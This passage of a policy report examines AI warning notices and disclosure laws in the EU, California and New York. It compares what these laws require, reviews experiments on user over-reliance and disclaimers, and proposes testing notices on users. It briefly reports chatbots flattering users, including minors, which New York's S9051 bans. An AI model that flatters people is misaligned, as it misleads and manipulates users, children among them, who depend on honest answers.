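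The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to enable the people who oversee an AI system to understand its limitations, to override or stop it, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically. A provider could try to meet that last duty with a general warning, but the warning would be about the user's weaknesses rather than the system's.

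These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that entered into force six days earlier, National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

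Article 50, the Act's transparency rule for the general public, has applied since August 2026 and requires much less. Companies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and make AI-generated content identifiable. They don't have to add that the system makes mistakes.

### The United States: notices for consumers, and some bans

California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must make clear that it isn't one. The operator must also disclose that such chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors", but doesn't have to state what could go wrong. At least every three hours, it must remind users it knows are minors to take a break.

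In September 2026, California replaced operators' duties towards known minors with stricter ones in SB 1119. Lawmakers called it Adam's Law, after a teenager who died by suicide following conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The new law still includes periodic notices, but it also regulates the product. The default settings must limit children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and operators must assess the risks to children before release, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*.

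New York has gone further with S9051, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which bans chatbot companies from offering certain features, including flattery, unless they have established that the user is an adult. The bill does not require warnings, although Ibrahim and colleagues cite it as an example of legislators considering warning labels. Governor Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The bill's text and Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* both give a start date of 1 January 2027, but Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* reports a six-month delay.

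Since 2023, California has required disclosure of the limits of partial automation in new cars, but not the reasons for those limits. Under SB 1398, California Legislature's *Vehicles* (2022), buyers of cars with these features, which drivers must keep supervising, must receive a separate notice that "clearly describes the functions and limitations" of the feature. A carmaker can comply by including the sentence about stopped cars, without mentioning guardrails. The version in California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5* was unchanged in December 2025.

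Federal law on clinical software comes closest to requiring reasons. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals from regulation as medical devices. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. A program that recommends a blood thinner might therefore show the patient's age and heart rhythm and the guideline it applied. These details would explain the recommendation but not the program's limits. The doctor wouldn't learn, for example, that the program does badly for patients with kidney disease, or why.

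| Law and status in December 2026 | Errors happen | How often | Where | Why | Harm | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 (apply from December 2027) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not directly | Yes | Deployer |
| California SB 243 (law; duties to minors replaced by SB 1119) | No | No | No | No | Hinted at | Consumer |
| California SB 1398 (in force) | Implied | No | Yes | No | No | Car buyer |
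| New York accuracy notice (vetoed) | Yes | No | No | No | No | Any user |
| New York S9051 (signed) | No | No | No | No | No | Nobody; it bans features |
| US Cures Act exemption (law since 2016) | No | No | No | For answers, not limits | No | Health professional |

### Do the required notices match the evidence?

New York's vetoed notice has the weakest support. The final text, New York State Assembly's *Notices on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), set a penalty of up to $1,000 for each user who didn't receive the notice, but didn't require any information about where or how often a system fails. Most people already know that AI makes mistakes, and the trial of ChatGPT's standard notice was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. ChatGPT already displays such a notice, so it would have needed little change. The bill would have had more effect on a product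 such as Grok, whose warning is in the terms of service and not on the screen where people type.

Hochul objected that the bill took a "one-size-fits-all approach" and would have covered artistic content that nobody expects to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, had also argued in its request for a veto that people ignore warnings they see too often. Its examples were cookie notices and hospital alarms, so they don't show whether chatbot users do the same. Some of its other objections were to terms such as "inappropriate" and "consistently", which appear in an earlier version, New York State Senate's *Requires warnings on generative artificial intelligence systems* (2025), but not in the final text.

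In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, telling people that a chatbot isn't human had no measurable effect on trust or influence. This is weak evidence against SB 243, because the law's notice is meant to prevent deception and the participants presumably already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The notice also doesn't help people who know they are using AI decide when to doubt an answer.

The content SB 1398 requires is more useful, because descriptions of specific situations improved drivers' behaviour in several experiments. The law's weakness is that the buyer gets the notice only once, on the day they collect the car. It covers only new cars, so it doesn't guarantee a notice to a second owner, or to a family member who borrows the car. A software update triggers a new notice only if it adds a feature, so the law doesn't require the maker to tell the owner if an update changes which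 stopped vehicles the car brakes for.

SB 1398 also bans feature names that make a car sound more capable than it is. This ban may matter more than the notice, since a driver sees the name far more often. In a separate case, the California DMV concluded that Tesla's names "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name "Autopilot" (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*). No experiment described so far tested a notice against a product name that contradicts it, so the trials may overstate what a notice achieves when cars are sold under such names.

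The AI Act's requirement for accuracy figures is sensible, but deployers will need to do some arithmetic before they can use them. Suppose a system catches 90% of fraudulent benefit claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In an office where 1 claim in 100 is fraudulent, 1,000 claims produce about 9 correct flags and 50 false ones, so a flag is right only 15% of the time. Where 1 claim in 5 is fraudulent, a flag is right 82% of the time, so the provider can't give both offices a single figure for how often flags are right.

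An accuracy figure can also mislead if the provider measured the system without its users. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues (2026) in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them identified one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their ordinary resources. If a company truthfully published "95% accurate", a patient who took that as their own chance of getting the right answer would greatly overestimate it.

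Sending the information to a deployer helps because a hospital, for example, can give its staff time to read the instructions and let them practise on cases the system gets wrong, which consumers can rarely do. But neither training nor a reminder to check fully prevents over-reliance, as the trained physicians and the students in the Berlin experiments showed.

### The case for notices that don't change behaviour

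A notice can be worth requiring even if it doesn't change how people use a system, partly because it can help them decide whether to use the system at all. Someone who spends every morning in traffic jams may want to know, before paying for cruise control, that it doesn't respond to stopped cars. Experiments can't measure this benefit if they assign people a system and record only how they use it. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings about flattery made people slightly less likely to want to use the chatbot again, which hints at this benefit.

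Another reason to require disclosure is accountability. If a carmaker states that its system works at up to 130 km/h and the system fails at 100, the statement helps an injured driver show that the product was defective. If the company's internal tests found a weakness that it left out of the disclosure, a regulator can compare the disclosure with the test records.

Disclosure can help users who never read it, because auditors and journalists can use it. A journalist who studies the error rates of five hiring systems, for example, can publish a comparison that helps thousands of applicants who will never see the instructions. Similarly, SB 243 requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services, along with their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. A state office will publish data from the reports.

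These arguments support specific information much better than general warnings. Nobody can use the sentence "outputs may be inaccurate" to compare two products or prove that a company broke a promise. The instructions required under the AI Act would be more useful, but Article 13 only requires providers to give them to deployers, so outsiders may have trouble getting them.

Requiring a notice may also do some harm if legislators then feel that they have dealt with the problem and don't pass something better, though that is hard to test. In New York, at least, the governor vetoed the notice and signed the ban within a month.

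### Does a warning protect the company?

Avoiding liability for errors gives companies another motive for posting disclaimers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, suggests that there are limits to the protection disclaimers give. The airline's chatbot told a customer that passengers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, although another page on the same website correctly said they couldn't. The airline refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

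Blanchard and colleagues read the case as a sign that disclosure gives companies limited protection, but the evidence is fairly indirect. The airline relied on correct information elsewhere on its site, not on a notice beside the chat warning that answers might be wrong, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how much such a notice would count. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. But it didn't expect a customer to check one part of a company's website against another, which fits the experiments in which many people didn't check.

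Courts have been harder on professionals. Judges in several countries have penalised lawyers for filing AI-invented citations, treating the errors as the lawyers' own failure to check. By May 2026, a public database had catalogued 1,434 cases of AI-invented material in legal proceedings, according to Blanchard and colleagues. Many of those lawyers had presumably seen a notice telling them to check important information. Unlike the airline's customer, lawyers are expected to check information as part of their job, and they have the training and databases to do it.

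The legal protection a notice gives a company affects how the company writes it. If listing a limit were enough to avoid paying for an accident, a manufacturer would have a strong reason to list every limit it could think of, and the notice would look like Kia's manual. SB 1398 guards against this by stating that compliance does not limit a manufacturer's liability for negligence or a defective product. The manufacturer therefore still has a financial reason to fix the limit or to describe it in a way that prevents crashes.

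### Disclaimers that disappeared

Another weakness of voluntary notices is that companies can drop them. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images. They searched the answers for disclaimers saying that the AI was not a doctor or could not replace medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025 for questions, and from about 20% in 2023 to about 1% in 2025 for images.

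Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, suggests that companies may be removing disclaimers to win trust and attract users. O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, also reports Pataranutaporn's view that a company that leaves users to judge its answers frees itself from having to give correct ones. A more innocent explanation is that developers may have stopped training models to add warnings because users found them tiresome or the answers had improved.

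The study counted disclaimers but didn't measure users' behaviour, so it can't show that anyone became less careful. Losing these disclaimers could still matter more than losing a permanent banner, because a disclaimer inside an answer about chest pain appears only with medical questions, when someone might act on the reply. In the drone experiment, well-timed messages changed behaviour more than permanent ones. But "I am not a doctor" is still general in that it doesn't indicate which medical answers tend to be wrong.

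A law could stop companies from quietly dropping notices. But New York's bill would have required a notice only on the user interface, so a company could have complied while removing every medical disclaimer from its answers.

### Should the law require a reason?

Explaining why a system has its limits seemed to help users in Itoh's micro-world and Matsuo's driving simulator, so legislators could also require disclosures to give reasons. This would be easy for cruise control, because the carmaker already knows them.

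For a language model, nobody may know. A developer can find by testing that a model often miscounts the days between two dates, without being able to say why it failed on one pair of dates and succeeded on another. If the law required a cause anyway, the company would probably supply one of these:

| Reason given | What a user could do with it |
|---|---|
| "Due to technical limitations" | Nothing |
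| "The model predicts likely words" | Doubt every answer equally |
| "The training data contained few examples like this" | Doubt other rare cases, if the claim is true |
| "The model has no calendar and estimates dates from text" | Doubt other date questions; use a calendar |

The first reason is as empty as the one in the copying-machine experiment. The second, like the tree shading in the soldier task, is true but doesn't show people where to stop relying on the system. A company could comply with a badly drafted law by giving either one.

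The third and fourth are more useful, but a developer might not be able to prove them. A plausible wrong reason is worse than an uninformative one, because people will act on it. Suppose a company says its classifier confuses clouds with glaciers because both are white, when the real cause is their texture. Users would doubt its answers on snowfields, where it does well, and trust it on grey, dirty glaciers, which it often gets wrong.

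A better rule would require makers to state a cause only where they know it and have evidence for it, and otherwise to state "We do not know why this happens." That sentence is also informative, because users who know that nobody understands a failure have good reason not to assume that it occurs only in the cases listed. No experiment described so far has tested how people respond to this disclosure.

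Regulators would also need a way to tell a real reason from an empty one. They could test whether people who read the reason can correctly predict a failure that the notice doesn't list. The guardrail explanation passes this test, but "due to technical limitations" fails. They could run it on ordinary readers in an afternoon, and it would also identify reasons that lead people to the wrong predictions.

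The Cures Act instead calls for disclosure of the basis for each recommendation. This suits a program that applies a published guideline, which a doctor can check. It is less suited to a language model because a fluent justification can lead people to accept a wrong answer, as in the trial by Kim and colleagues.

### Limits that go out of date

An accurate statement of what an AI system cannot do may soon become outdated. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

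That is an average gain of about three percentage points a month. A company that wrote "this kind of system fails at almost all freelance projects" in a 2025 manual would have been right, but a customer who still believed it a year later would have turned down a lot of usable work. The same Anthropic table lists about 21% for two other leading models, so a customer who read about the 41.3% but used one of those could make the opposite mistake and expect twice as much as it delivers. A disclosed limit therefore needs a date and the name of the version it applies to.

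Constantly updating notices would force users to keep relearning them. Explaining why a limit exists has an advantage here that the experiments didn't test. Drivers who know that a cruise control ignores stopped cars because of its radar have grounds to ask whether a new model with a different sensor has the same limit. Without that explanation, they can't tell which changes to the car would remove the limit.

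Some disclosure laws accommodate frequent updates better than others. Article 13 allows providers to supply digital instructions, which they can revise, and requires them to describe any changes to the system that they had planned at the time of its first assessment. A dealer can't revise a printed notice after giving it to a car buyer. The vetoed New York notice would have needed updating least, because "may be inaccurate" says so little that it would stay true as the systems change.

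### Alternatives to a static notice

The law could require a system to give users a cue when it is likely to fail, wherever the maker can detect the risky situation. Users wouldn't have to relearn anything when the system changes, as they would with a manual. A cue can't cover failures that the software doesn't detect, but an accuracy notice wouldn't tell users about those either, unless the maker had found them in testing.

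A maker can also fix the limit into the product. A lane-keeping system could switch off in thick fog after alerting the driver, and a chatbot could decline to calculate a drug dose. Say that 100 of every 1,000 requests to a chatbot are beyond its abilities and always get a wrong answer, while the other 900 get a right one. Software that blocks 80 of those 100, and mistakenly blocks 90 of the other 900, would have this effect:

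| | No blocking | Blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers given | 900 | 810 |
| Wrong answers given | 100 | 20 |
| Share of answers that are wrong | 10% | 2.4% |

Blocking deprives users of 90 good answers and spares them 80 bad ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile for drug doses but not for film trivia. The remaining 20 errors may be harder to catch, because people could assume that the system blocks any answer likely to be wrong. Blocking has the great advantage of protecting people who never read disclosures.

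New York's ban on flattery and California's time limits for children are legal versions of this approach. They don't rely on users paying attention, but they need clear definitions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A chatbot that praises a child's correct homework might be flattering the child or just telling the truth.

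Blanchard and colleagues describe two further measures for organisations that offer chatbots to customers. The organisation can have the chatbot draw its answers from a set of verified documents, or have a person review some answers before customers see them. A chatbot that quoted the refund policy would have helped Air Canada's customer more than any warning about one that misstated it.

Finally, the law could require companies to test a notice on users before releasing the product. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that researchers should test such interventions instead of assuming that they work, especially when legislators are considering them. This testing could start with the AI Act. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats an overseer's understanding of a system's limitations and awareness of automation bias as parts of effective oversight.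 Inspectors can use a checklist to confirm that the instructions cover both, but they would need an experiment to find out whether people who read them catch more wrong outputs.

Such a test would be cheap for a chatbot. A company would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in how often people accept wrong advice. Comparing three groups (no notice, the limit alone, and the limit with a reason) would therefore take about 1,170 people. At the $12 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, 15-minute sessions would cost about $3,500 in wages. A carmaker's test would cost much more because participants would have to use a simulator. The chatbot test would have to include right advice as well as wrong.

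Companies would also have an interest in the test results. Blanchard and colleagues cite a US case against Evolv, which marketed an AI scanner as a weapons detector. The scanner missed handguns, and the company removed negative findings from a report it had commissioned. A duty to test should therefore involve outside researchers, or at least require companies to register the study design in advance and publish all the results.

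Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, who sponsored New York's vetoed bill, hopes to agree on a new version with Governor Hochul in 2027. The new bill could require companies to show that their notice helps people reject wrong answers without making them reject right ones, rather than prescribe one sentence for every product. This would partly address her complaint about a single rule for all systems, and it would let companies add a reason if that turned out to help.
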